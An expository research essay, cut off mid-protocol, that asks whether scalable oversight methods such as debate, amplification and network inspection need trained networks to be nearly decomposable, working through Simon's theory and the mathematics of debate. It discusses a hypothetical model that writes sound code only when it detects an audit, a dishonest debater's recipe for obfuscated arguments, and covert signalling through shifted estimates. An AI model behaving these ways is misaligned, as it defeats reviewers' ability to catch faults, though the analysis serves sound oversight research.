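# Does scalable oversight depend on near-decomposability in trained networks?

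## The claim and the terms it uses

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that seeks ways to judge AI work that a human could not evaluate unaided. Its methods give the judge help, such as a second AI system that looks for mistakes, a crowd of assistants who each take a piece of the problem, or tools for looking inside the system that did the work. Most of these methods divide something large into pieces a person can manage, which works only if the pieces can be handled separately. The economist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are "weak, but not negligible". Whether the neural networks behind modern AI have this structure is a separate question from whether oversight would fail without it, though the two are easily confused.

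### A change too large to review

A company asks an AI model to make its payment system faster. The model submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits that a reviewer must approve before they enter the shared code. The edits change 30,000 lines across 400 files, and the reviewer has one afternoon to check them.

Her position is no longer unusual. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. By Anthropic's definition, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it end to end while a human supervises, corrects and approves the work, whether or not she understands it.

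Bodkin and colleagues also compare two definitions of scalable oversight. Dario Amodei and colleagues, who named the problem in 2016, wanted to train AI well with limited human attention. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues used the term to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The reviewer could face either problem. She may be able to follow any single file but lack the time for all 400, or she may be unable to tell whether even one file is right. Bodkin and colleagues expect AI to produce more work than reviewers have time to check long before it produces work that experts can't understand. Splitting up the work clearly helps with volume, but it helps with difficulty only if a hard question breaks into easier ones, which is a much stronger assumption. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) sets a strict requirement for any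 method, which must stay reliable even when the overseer, the person or trusted model judging the work, cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

In debate, two models argue about the change and a weaker judge, here the reviewer, decides who is right. Each exchange narrows the dispute until it rests on a point small enough for her to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works through a pull request of this kind. The critic says that a function returns a wrong value on a certain input, and the defender, the model that wrote the code, traces the function step by step. The critic picks out one step, a call to an outside library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The reviewer settles the dispute by looking up the version number, having read almost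 none of the 30,000 lines.

In amplification, the reviewer breaks her question into subquestions, hands them to many assistants and combines their answers. The assistants may do the same with assistants of their own, and developers can then train a model to imitate what the whole tree produces. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page from a research organisation that studied the idea, describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes but can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself who work so fast that they answer at once. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, the second level holds 10,000.

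Both methods are still mostly research proposals. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that such techniques might not scale to superhuman systems.

### Inside the model

The model that wrote the change is a neural network, a very large arithmetic procedure arranged in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome on. Training sets the weights automatically by nudging them, often billions at a time, in whatever direction improves the output. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the numbers that the neurons produce on one particular input, so they differ between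 editing payment code and writing a birthday poem, although the weights are the same.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples, such as the company's own code. Ablation means disabling or replacing part of a network to see what changes. A researcher might set a group of neurons to zero, ask for the payment change again, and find that the database queries are garbled while the rest of the code is fine.

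A result like that would hint at near-decomposability. In a nearly decomposable network, the weights or activations divide into groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between them. Coupling is how much a change in one group alters the behaviour of another. Some coupling is necessary, because a group of neurons for database queries that affected nothing else would contribute nothing to the finished code. Coupling also comes in degrees, so the claim that oversight needs near-decomposability is vague until someone specifies how weak the coupling must be.

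Researchers also have to find the groups, if a trained network has any, because they are not labelled. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research that tries to reverse-engineer networks, treats decomposition as the first step in that work. It cautions that networks do not split naturally into the units engineers built them from, whether neurons, layers or attention heads (the components of a language model that carry information from one word to another).

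### Task, record and network

In the reviewer's case, the task, the record and the network might each be decomposable, and any one of them can be decomposable when the other two are not. The task is decomposable if the question "is this change correct?" splits into smaller questions that people can answer almost independently; Ought speaks of "small and mostly independent tasks". The record is decomposable if she can check the model's written reasoning, or the messages behind its answer, piece by piece. The network is decomposable if its weights or activations divide into weakly coupled parts.

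Suppose the change replaces an outdated function in 400 places, none of which affects the others. The task splits easily among forty colleagues, who can take ten places each. But the model's notes may still be one long ramble in which every remark relies on shorthand from pages earlier, and the network that produced them may not separate into nearly independent parts.

Now suppose the change repairs a fault in which simultaneous payments block one another forever. Nobody can find the right repair one file at a time, because each choice about which payment waits for which constrains all the other choices. But the model could attach a formal proof that the blocking can no longer happen. Each line of the proof follows from earlier lines by a stated rule, so a reviewer or a small program can check it line by line. The record therefore decomposes even though the task of finding the repair did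 not, and this again holds however the network is arranged.

Suppose instead that the same repair comes from a network with neatly separate groups of neurons for database language, timing and English prose, and that the model submits only code with the message "fixed". The reviewer can't divide either the task or the record of the work into parts she could check separately. A map of the neuron groups might show her where the network computed the timing, but it wouldn't show her that the timing is right.

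An orderly written record of a model's reasoning does not show that the network itself is near-decomposable. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) warn in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a model's explanation need not describe how the model produced its answer, and that written reasoning can omit factors that biased the result. There may well be causal links, and training on separable tasks may tend to produce separable networks, but this has to be measured because the definitions don't guarantee it.

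### How strong a claim, and for which overseer

The claim that scalable oversight depends on near-decomposability in trained networks could mean that decomposability is necessary (oversight fails without it), sufficient (oversight works wherever it holds), or only helpful (oversight takes less work or becomes more accurate as coupling falls). It also matters whether the overseer reads only text, such as code, notes and debate transcripts, or also inspects the network's weights and activations. Two models might produce identical changes to payment code, though one always writes sound code and the other does so only when its input suggests an audit. A reviewer can't tell these models apart by reading the change, which is a good reason to inspect the weights and activations too.

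The claim that oversight needs near-decomposability in the network looks doubtful for a reviewer who reads only text, since she never examines the network. Zhang and colleagues describe "verifiability without transparency", in which a reviewer accepts or rejects a claim using checks she carries out herself, with no access to the model's internal state. Their example is a conference schedule, but the same reasoning applies to the payment change. If the change must meet 200 requirements and she tests one at random, a faulty change fails the test with probability at least 1/200, whatever the model replies. To bring the chance of missing a single violation below 5%, she would need about 600 random draws with replacement, so she would do better to check the whole list once. If a faulty change violates a tenth of the requirements, 29 draws are enough. Her success therefore depends on how errors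 are spread through the work and whether she can test each requirement separately, which are properties of the task and the record.

The network's structure could still affect the judge indirectly. Daniel Filan argued in his 2020 post *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* that debate needs transparency tools to work well, because debaters have to know when their opponents are being deceitful. On that view, the judge reads only text but the debaters inspect each other's networks, so a network too tangled to inspect would undermine the debate. A tangled network might also be bad at producing arguments that break into checkable steps. Anyone defending the claim that scalable oversight requires near-decomposability would have to provide evidence for these possibilities.

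The claim that scalable oversight requires near-decomposability is more plausible for the reviewer who inspects the network. If every group of neurons strongly affects every other, she cannot study one group without studying them all. But she may not need to understand the whole network. An activation pattern that reliably appears whenever the model inserts a back door would alert her even if the groups were this interdependent.

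The claim that near-decomposability is sufficient for scalable oversight is a strong one. A network might divide cleanly into parts that are each too big or too strange for anyone to understand. In the discussion under Filan's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that human-interpretable modularity would be easy to identify even where it exists. Separable weights also don't protect a reviewer who reads only text from a persuasive false argument.

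The argument for the remaining version of the claim, that near-decomposability helps, is about how much work oversight takes. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) states that once researchers extract relatively independent modules, they can verify each in isolation. If a network has 100 independent parts, an inspector has 100 things to study. If every pair of parts also interacts in ways she must understand, she has another 4,950. Shah wrote that if networks are "nice and modular", the work of understanding them grows in proportion to their size, and human effort might stay a constant share of the total cost. If they aren't, oversight takes a larger and larger share. He thought the second outcome more likely, and guessed that even proportional growth might leave a well-understood system 100 times as expensive as an opaque one. Filan largely accepted the point about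 growth and gave it as his reason for researching how to make networks modular.

Different observations would bear on each version.

| Network decomposability is … | Overseer who sees only text | Overseer who also inspects the network |
|---|---|---|
| necessary | For: judges fail with tangled networks and succeed once training separates them. Against: judges reliably assess the work of a network with strong coupling throughout. | For: inspectors find hidden faults only in separable networks. Against: inspectors reliably find them in a tangled one. |
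| sufficient | For: judges succeed with every separable network anyone tries. Against: judges keep accepting false arguments from a separable network. | For: inspectors find the planted fault in every separable network. Against: inspectors map the groups correctly and still miss the fault. |
| helpful | For: among equally capable networks, judges make fewer errors as coupling falls. Against: error rates stay the same. | For: inspection takes less time, or finds more, as coupling falls. Against: neither time nor findings change. |

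One clean counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity or sufficiency, while favourable cases can only add support. A clean counterexample is hard to produce because the experimenter has to know the right answer in advance, measure coupling in a way that others accept, and hold the task fixed. If the separable network also gets the easier pull request, the comparison can't isolate the effect of separability.

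### Where the claim comes from

No author seems to have asserted or denied the whole claim in print. The claim combines ideas from several literatures. The exchange between Filan and Shah comes closest, but it is more about how much effort it takes to understand networks than about whether debate or amplification succeeds.

The claim's earliest precursor comes from Simon, who gave a weaker and a stronger version within a few lines. The weaker version is that near-decomposability is "a major facilitating factor" in understanding complex systems. The stronger is that important systems without such structure may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", which makes near-decomposability close to necessary. But Simon was writing about scientists who want to understand a system. The reviewer wants to know whether a piece of code is safe to approve, and she might manage that while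 understanding very little about the model that wrote it.

Researchers who design oversight methods mostly set conditions on the task rather than on the trained network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the systems under supervision "opaque" and require that the problem and the argument about it break down in suitable ways. Some methods do not require even that. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) presents a method for tasks that are not easily decomposable, in which experts in different fields each say only which answers are wrong. For the payment system, a database engineer who could not certify the whole change might still rule out one proposed diagnosis of a failure.

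In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that complex systems "cannot easily be reduced to simple mechanisms", so taking a network apart piece by piece may be the wrong way to study it. Their argument casts doubt on whether networks decompose, but leaves open whether oversight needs them to. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, and an overseer who inspects the network needs it to be decomposable, then inspection faces a serious problem. A reviewer who reads only text would be unaffected, unless Filan is right about what debaters need to see.

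## Simon's argument and the mathematics of weak coupling

Simon was more hopeful about complex systems than Hendrycks and Hiscott are. In 1962 he argued that systems built from stable parts should be common, because they form faster than others, and that weak links between parts make a system much easier to describe. He based the claim about speed on a parable and the claim about description on a theorem he had proved with the economist Albert Ando. A neural network might satisfy the assumptions behind one of these claims but not the other.

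### The watchmakers

Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus answers the phone, his unfinished watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only the unit he is assembling, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

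*The Architecture of Complexity* puts numbers on the story. Suppose the phone rings with probability p = 0.01 while either man is adding a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which has probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million. Hora needs only ten in a row, which has probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9, but he has to manage it 111 times per watch (100 small units, ten larger ones and the watch itself). Simon reckoned that an interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about five. He multiplied the three ratios:

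(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99¹⁰ / 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ (1/111) × 20 × 20,000 ≈ 3,600

He rounded this up and concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

The shortcut overstates Hora's advantage because it counts five additions per attempt, when nine in ten of his attempts succeed and each success takes ten. If p is the chance of an interruption during each addition, the expected number of additions before a watchmaker gets n in a row is ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p. At p = 0.01, this comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora's 111 units together, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. Almost all of Hora's advantage comes from interruptions that destroy unfinished work, so it depends heavily on p. If p is 0.001, Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long.

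Simon warned readers not to take the number seriously, and drew a looser lesson about evolution, that complex forms arise much faster if there are stable intermediate forms. He used this to explain why nature contains so many hierarchies, by which he meant systems made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own; among the possible complex forms, hierarchies "are the ones that have the time to evolve".

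The parable explains how a watch is assembled, though, not how it runs. In a finished watch the wheels drive one another, so jamming one stops the rest, whichever watchmaker built it. Stable subassemblies can therefore be tightly coupled once they are in place, and Simon needed a separate argument to show what follows when they are weakly coupled.

### Rooms and cubicles

His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures vary widely across the building. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building is at almost one temperature.

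Simon wrote the rates of heat flow as a matrix, a square table with a row and a column for each cubicle. For two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each, it might look like this:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | ε | ε |
| **A2** | 1 | – | ε | ε |
| **B1** | ε | ε | – | 1 |
| **B2** | ε | ε | 1 | – |

The large numbers are in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room. Simon called a matrix nearly decomposable if no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε.

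It follows that in systems of this kind, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only "in an aggregate way" in the long run. Once the temperatures of the cubicles in room B have evened out, someone studying room A needs only one temperature reading for the whole of B instead of separate readings for B1 and B2.

If both propositions held for an AI system, someone inspecting it could study one part for a while without looking at the rest, and then replace that part with a short summary when she wanted to understand the whole.

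### What the theorem guarantees

The proof is in Simon and Ando (1961), *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, and later writers call the result the Simon–Ando theorem. It applies to systems that change by the same linear rule at every step, x(t + 1) = Ax(t), where x lists the state of every part and A is the matrix of influences. The matrix must have the form A = A* + εC, where A* contains only the influences within blocks, C contains the links between blocks, and ε sets how strong those links are.

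*Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (Yu, Delvenne and colleagues, 2020) gives a modern version. For any error tolerance, if the coupling between blocks is weak enough, there is a time T such that two approximations stay within that tolerance. Until T, you can treat the blocks as unconnected. After T, you can track a single total for each block and recover the details from it.

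Shpak, Stadler and colleagues point out in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* that the two approximations hold at different times. At first the blocks are independent, but no single number describes a block because its internal state has not settled. Once it settles, each block is for a time both independent and easy to summarise. Later, the links between blocks begin to matter, so the blocks are no longer independent, but the summaries still work. A system may therefore have parts that can be studied alone but not replaced with a summary, or the reverse.

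The theorem establishes that a small enough ε exists but doesn't give its size. In *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, Courtois (1975) showed that the accuracy depends on the maximum coupling between blocks, how firmly each block holds together inside (its "indecomposability"), and conditioning, which is roughly how sensitive a block's own solution is to small changes in its entries. He also gave a procedure for computing estimates in ε² from the properties of the separate blocks. According to *Near complete decomposability* (1997), the error of his method is of order ε, so halving a small coupling should roughly halve the error.

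Whether a system counts as weakly coupled can depend on how coupling is measured. Dayar and Stewart, in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, study systems that move between states with fixed probabilities. For each state they add up the probabilities of leaving its block, and they take the largest of these totals as the degree of coupling. In an eight-state example from Courtois, the degree of coupling is 0.001, close to the largest single link between blocks, which is 0.0009. In a large system the two measures can differ much more, because many small links can add up to a large total.

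### A hundred rooms

In a simple example, m rooms contain two cubicles each. Heat flows at rate 1 between the two cubicles in a room, and at rate ε = 0.01 between every pair of cubicles in different rooms.

Heat flowing through the partition between a room's two cubicles warms the cooler one and cools the warmer one, which shrinks their temperature difference at rate 2. Each of the 2(m − 1) cubicles in other rooms also pulls both of them towards its own temperature at rate ε. The temperature difference within a room therefore decays at rate 2 + 2(m − 1)ε.

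Each room's average temperature moves towards that of every other room at rate 2ε, because each cubicle exchanges heat with two cubicles in every other room. With m rooms, the gaps between these averages close at rate 2mε.

| Rooms | Decay rate inside a room | Decay rate between rooms | Share of the between-room gap left when 1% of the inside difference remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 91% |
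| 10 | 2.18 | 0.20 | 66% |
| 100 | 3.98 | 2.00 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 21.98 | 20.00 | 1.5% |

With two rooms, each room settles internally about 50 times as fast as the whole building. With a hundred, it settles only twice as fast, so there is no longer a useful period in which each room has settled and the others can be ignored. The individual links are no stronger, but each cubicle now has 198 weak links with a combined strength of 1.98, compared with 1 for the link to its neighbour. Dayar and Stewart's measure of coupling rises from 0.02 to 1.98.

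The hundred-room building still fits Simon's 1962 definition of a nearly decomposable matrix, because no entry outside the blocks exceeds 0.01. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a larger building needs a smaller ε. With a hundred rooms, ε would have to fall to about 0.0002 to restore the fifty-fold separation. Simon's 2002 definition, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Decomposable System*, handles this case better. It is based on how rapidly interactions bring things to equilibrium, and the hundred-room building doesn't meet it.

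Adding rooms doesn't by itself remove the separation between the two decay rates. If each room exchanges heat with only four others, differences inside a room decay at 2.08 and differences between rooms at no more than 0.16, however many rooms the building has. Real buildings are like this because a room has a limited number of walls.

In this example, summarizing the rooms works better than treating them as independent. Every cubicle in a room has identical links to the outside, so the room averages follow an exact rule of their own, even with a thousand rooms. Dayar and Stewart call a system with this kind of symmetry lumpable, and they expect only a small percentage of the systems that arise in practice to be lumpable. Still, the example shows that a heavily interconnected system can have an accurate short description.

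Courtois's condition on the inside of the blocks can also fail. In the two-room example, if one room has a thicker partition that heat crosses at rate 0.02 instead of 1, temperature differences inside that room decay at 0.06, hardly faster than the 0.04 between rooms. Because of that one room, the building no longer has a clear separation between fast and slow decay. Yu and colleagues object to the classical theorem because it requires every block to settle faster than anything escapes from any block, and they see little reason for such uniformity to emerge by itself in a large, mixed network.

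Their remedy is to assess each group separately. An imaginary walker starts at a random node in the group and wanders along the links. The group scores well at a given time if the walker is probably still inside it but its position no longer depends much on where it started. Groups may overlap, and a node may belong to none; in a network of word associations, "nature" belongs to five. On a standard test model of a power grid, the three natural groups scored between 0.75 and 0.81, and the two groups from an arbitrary split scored 0.61 and 0.65. When Yu and colleagues replaced a natural group with a single node, the simulated grid behaved much as before, while replacing an arbitrary group caused large errors. However, the test grid consists of three copies of a smaller grid with a few extra links, so its design largely determined the natural groups in advance.

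### How common is near-decomposability?

Simon called near-decomposability "a rather strong property for a matrix to possess" and said that vanishingly few of the systems one could imagine have it, and that the smaller ε must be, the fewer systems qualify. But he claimed that it is common in nature, with molecules as his clearest example. The covalent bonds within a molecule have energies of around 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that can link one molecule to another.

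Simon had to stretch his definition of near-decomposability to fit his own economic example. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, so a table of the flows between them looks nearly decomposable, but consumption is strongly linked to most of the other subsystems. A disturbance can spread through such a hub to almost any part of the economy.

Simon also saw a problem with the evidence. He suggested that systems without hierarchy tend to escape our understanding. If so, a list of well-understood systems will be full of hierarchies even if the world is not. He did not try to settle whether we understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it only looks hierarchical because we fail to understand the rest. But he thought the evolutionary argument made the first explanation "at least half the truth".

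Later writers disagree about how much of Simon's argument holds. Levin writes in the commentary *The Architect of Complexity* that the similarities Simon found across fields go well beyond metaphor. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, accepts the theory but observes that the matrices of real systems often don't have Simon's tidy blocks. Yang therefore sorts the links by order of magnitude and looks for groups at each level in turn. The analyst uses knowledge of the subject to decide where one level stops and the next begins, so some of the structure found may result from the choice of cut-offs.

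The theorem applies only partly to evolution, where Simon drew his main lesson. Shpak and colleagues asked whether an evolving population settles quickly around a local peak of fitness and crosses to other peaks only slowly. With mutation alone, it does so in a wide range of cases if mutations are rare enough. With recombination, in which offspring mix the genes of two parents, the condition for this behavior is hard to satisfy. They conclude that the theorem doesn't seem to cover other kinds of decomposition that matter in evolution.

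The sharpest criticism concerns research on the brain. In *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, Schierwagen (2018) argues that researchers assume near-decomposability without showing it. He also objects that they expect each function to have its own brain region, when one function may be spread over many regions and one region may serve many functions. He quotes the biologist Richard Levins, who around 1970 described systems whose components "have evolved together, and are not even obviously separable". This description could also fit a neural network, whose weights all change together during training.

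Schierwagen goes too far when he says that the assumption must be abandoned. A mismatch between functions and places doesn't rule out weakly coupled parts, because they may not be the parts anyone expected. *Hierarchical modularity in human brain functional networks* (2010) also offers some direct evidence for modules in the brain. It reports modules within modules in brain-scan data and connects them to Simon's hypothesis, but leaves to future studies Simon's more interesting prediction that such structure helps a brain switch quickly between tasks.

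Watson and Pollack raise a different difficulty, which matters more for oversight, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*. They argue that modules with few connections between them can still depend strongly on one another, and that those few connections may be critical to what the system does. This conflicts with the common view that modules are approximately independent by definition.

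Suppose that, in the previous section's model that writes sound code only when its input suggests an audit, one group of neurons detects audits, another writes the code, and a single faint signal runs between them. The two groups are almost separate by any count of connections. An inspector who studied them one at a time might find a harmless audit detector and a capable code generator that can write both good and bad code. The danger comes from the signal between them, which makes the quality of the code depend on whether the model detects an audit.

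In Simon's defence, he never said weak links were unimportant. His second proposition allows the rest of the system to affect a part through an aggregate, which can be a single decisive number. Watson and Pollack's criticism applies to people who take "nearly decomposable" to mean they can ignore the connections.

### What plays the part of time in a neural network?

In the Simon–Ando theorem, time is the number of times the system applies its rule. At least three things in a neural network could count as time in this sense.

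The most obvious candidate is the sequence of layers through which a signal passes. Suppose that the neurons of every layer fall into two groups, and that at each layer 1% of the signal in either group leaks into the other. After ten layers, about 9% of what started in one group has crossed over. After 80 layers, 40% has, which is close to the 50% of complete mixing. So coupling that looks negligible in any one layer may not be negligible across a deep network. This example also fits the theorem more easily than a real network does, because it uses the same rule at every layer. Real layers have different weights, so a group in one layer may not correspond to any group in the next. The signal also stops at the last layer, possibly before reaching the long run that the theorem describes.

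Generated text is a better match in one respect, because a language model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and uses the same weights each time. But the model also takes its earlier output as input, so every part of the network can respond to every token. This makes the text like consumption in Simon's economy, a hub with strong links to nearly everything. Two groups of neurons with no direct connection could influence each other heavily through the text.

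Training steps fit the equations best, because near the end of training each step changes the weights by an approximately linear rule, x(t + 1) = (I − ηH)x(t). In this rule, x is the difference between the weights and their final values, I is the identity matrix, η is the step size, and H records how the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. If H is nearly block-diagonal, the theorem applies, and groups of weights finish learning almost independently. But this independence applies only to learning, and two groups could reach their final values separately and still interact strongly on every input the finished network receives.

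Applying the theorem to layers and tokens is also a problem because neural networks aren't linear. A common type of neuron outputs zero until its total input is positive, so a tiny signal from another group can determine whether the neuron is active. Researchers have extended the theorem beyond linear systems, but not nearly far enough to cover neural networks. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, proved similar long-run results for one class of nonlinear systems, which describe how prices change in an economy.

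The lesson about many weak links carries over more easily than the theorem, but it has to account for signs. Heat-flow rates are all positive, so they add up, but the effects of positive and negative weights can cancel. If a neuron receives 10,000 outside signals of size 0.01, their total is 100 when they all have the same sign, but typically only about 1 in size when their signs are random. Training doesn't choose signs at random, so the size of the actual total could be anywhere from 0 to 100. A small average weight between two groups is therefore not enough to show that they are weakly coupled.

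Simon had a physical explanation for near-decomposability that seems to fail altogether for neural networks. He noticed that things tend to be limited in how many strong bonds they can form at once. An atom can form only a few covalent bonds, and a person can hold only one conversation at a time, so strong interactions stay local and only weak ones are left to connect the resulting groups. An artificial neuron has no such limit, because it can have a large weight on every input. Simon himself remarked that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over great distances, and the attention heads in a language model do much the same for words that are far apart.

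### Training has no telephone

The watchmaker argument transfers even less well. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts weights that are all present from the start, with random initial values, rather than assembling a network from parts. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, so they can resume from the latest one after an interruption. This corresponds to p close to zero, where Tempus is as fast as Hora, or slightly faster because he has no subassemblies to join. So the parable gives no reason to expect training to favour networks made of separable parts.

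Simon did extend his argument to problem solving, which looks more like training. He imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. Recognisable signs of progress have the same role here as the stable subassembly. Gradient descent has such signs, since at every step it computes which way to move each weight.

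The clicks in Simon's safe are independent of one another, so once a dial is right, it stays right whatever happens to the other nine. In a network, however, the gradient for one weight depends on the current values of the others, and the best setting for that weight may shift as they change. Training adjusts all the weights a little at a time, and can reach a good solution in which no weight would be right without the rest. The clicks are also a property of the lock, so they show that the task is decomposable, but not how the burglar's mind, or a network that learns to open the safe, is organised inside.

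Training a model on one task and then on another may act like the telephone calls in Simon's parable, because the later training can overwrite what the model learned earlier. A skill that shared few weights with the rest of the network would be more likely to survive, much as Hora's finished units survive a call. If the analogy holds, networks that learn several tasks one after another, and keep them all, should be more separable than networks that learn the same tasks mixed together.

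## What the theory of debate and amplification assumes

The formal guarantees for debate do not depend on how separable training makes a network. The theorems treat a debater as a function from questions to answers. They specify which questions it must answer correctly and constrain how its answers fit together, but they place no condition on its weights or activations. The decomposability they use belongs to the argument the debaters present to the judge, so it is a form of record decomposability. Amplification relies more on task decomposability, because the assistants have to work out an answer piece by piece, while a judge in a debate only has to check an answer.

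### The factored cognition hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis is that combining enough of the small tasks Ought describes can answer questions far beyond the ability of any one person doing them. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people, Barnes and Christiano framed it as a claim about what AI models know. They thought it plausible that much of this knowledge is supported by long arguments in which a person could follow each step, even if nobody could read a whole argument.

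They added in a footnote that the argument need not match the reasoning the model used, which may have relied on shortcuts no person could understand. A chess program might recognise a won position from patterns that nobody can put into words. The argument that the position is won is a huge tree of moves and replies, each easy to check. The hypothesis could therefore hold for a model whose network doesn't divide into parts at all.

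Debate depends less on the hypothesis than amplification does. Debate requires that a suitable argument exist and that one of the debaters find it, while amplification requires the assistants to find the right subquestions themselves, which may take most of the effort.

### Debate over the steps of a computation

Theorists model an argument as the record of a computation, which is precise enough to prove things about. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers one small question at a time.

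Suppose the computation has 1,024 steps. The defender claims that all of them are correct, which means that both the first 512 and the last 512 are correct. The critic picks the half that contains a mistake, the defender splits that half again, and after ten rounds one step remains for the judge to check.

If the debaters are all-powerful, the judge needs to read very little of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits the judge must read. In one of their protocols, the defender writes down the result of every elementary operation and the critic points to one that is wrong. For a computation of about a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the operation, one for its claimed result and two for its inputs.

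But the critic has to know where the mistake is. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* distinguishes a short version of a computation, which an AI can judge, from a long version, which a person can judge. The long version may be far too long for any AI to write out, so recursive debate explores a single path through it, using the short version as a guide. This fails if the short version shows that there is a mistake but not which path leads to it.

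### A flaw that neither debater can find

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them.

In Barnes and Christiano's example, a dishonest debater argues that a large number has no prime factors by making two subclaims: it has none below some number X, and it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false, but it would have to factor the number to identify which one reliably in every round. Guessing would almost certainly fail, because the smaller factor has about a thousand binary digits, and finding it by repeatedly halving the range takes about a thousand correct guesses in a row.

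The honest debater can present the test result and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that this proof must contain a mistake too, though it can't say where. The judge must now compare two long arguments. Every step she checks in the honest one is correct, but so is almost every step she checks in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They don't think factoring itself would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. They were worried because they seemed able to build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions in their trials, and these looked much like honest arguments.

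They also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false. Defending each in the same way gives four statements, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, only one of them false, and the debater doesn't know which.

Amplification has the same weakness. According to a reply under the post, the equivalent is a tree of subquestions that includes some the model can't answer. Such a tree may look just like a good one until someone expands all of it.

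Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough that a random search would find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. Later protocols each took up one of these options.

Doubly-efficient debate takes the first approach. The defender must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so the critic can look for a mistake with ordinary effort. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes a version for judges whose answers vary. The defender states the probability of each outcome at every step, and if the critic objects to an estimate, the judge tests only that estimate by repeated sampling.

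This version already limits coupling. If small errors of size ε in the human answers can shift the probability of the final answer by at most Kε, the judge needs 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up. Even K = 1 requires about 20 million. These constants come from a proof and nobody would run the protocol with them, but the number of samples grows with K², so the judge needs a hundred times as many for an argument that magnifies errors ten times as much.

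The guarantee also covers only the verdict. A defender can shift its estimates slightly and still win, and over many rounds these shifts can convey a lot of information on a matter the judge never asked about.

### Prover-estimator debate

The second option leads to prover-estimator debate, in which the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the two models the prover and the estimator. The debate's depth, d, is the number of times the prover divides a claim. The debate also has a stability parameter, ρ, explained below.

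1. The prover answers the original question yes or no, and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no. If the result matches the prover's answer, the prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and a rule that both sides accepted in advance turns it into an answer to the claim above.
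4. The prover gains if this answer differs from the earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The estimator receives the opposite amount.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2. In the last round a person's judgement replaces the random draw.

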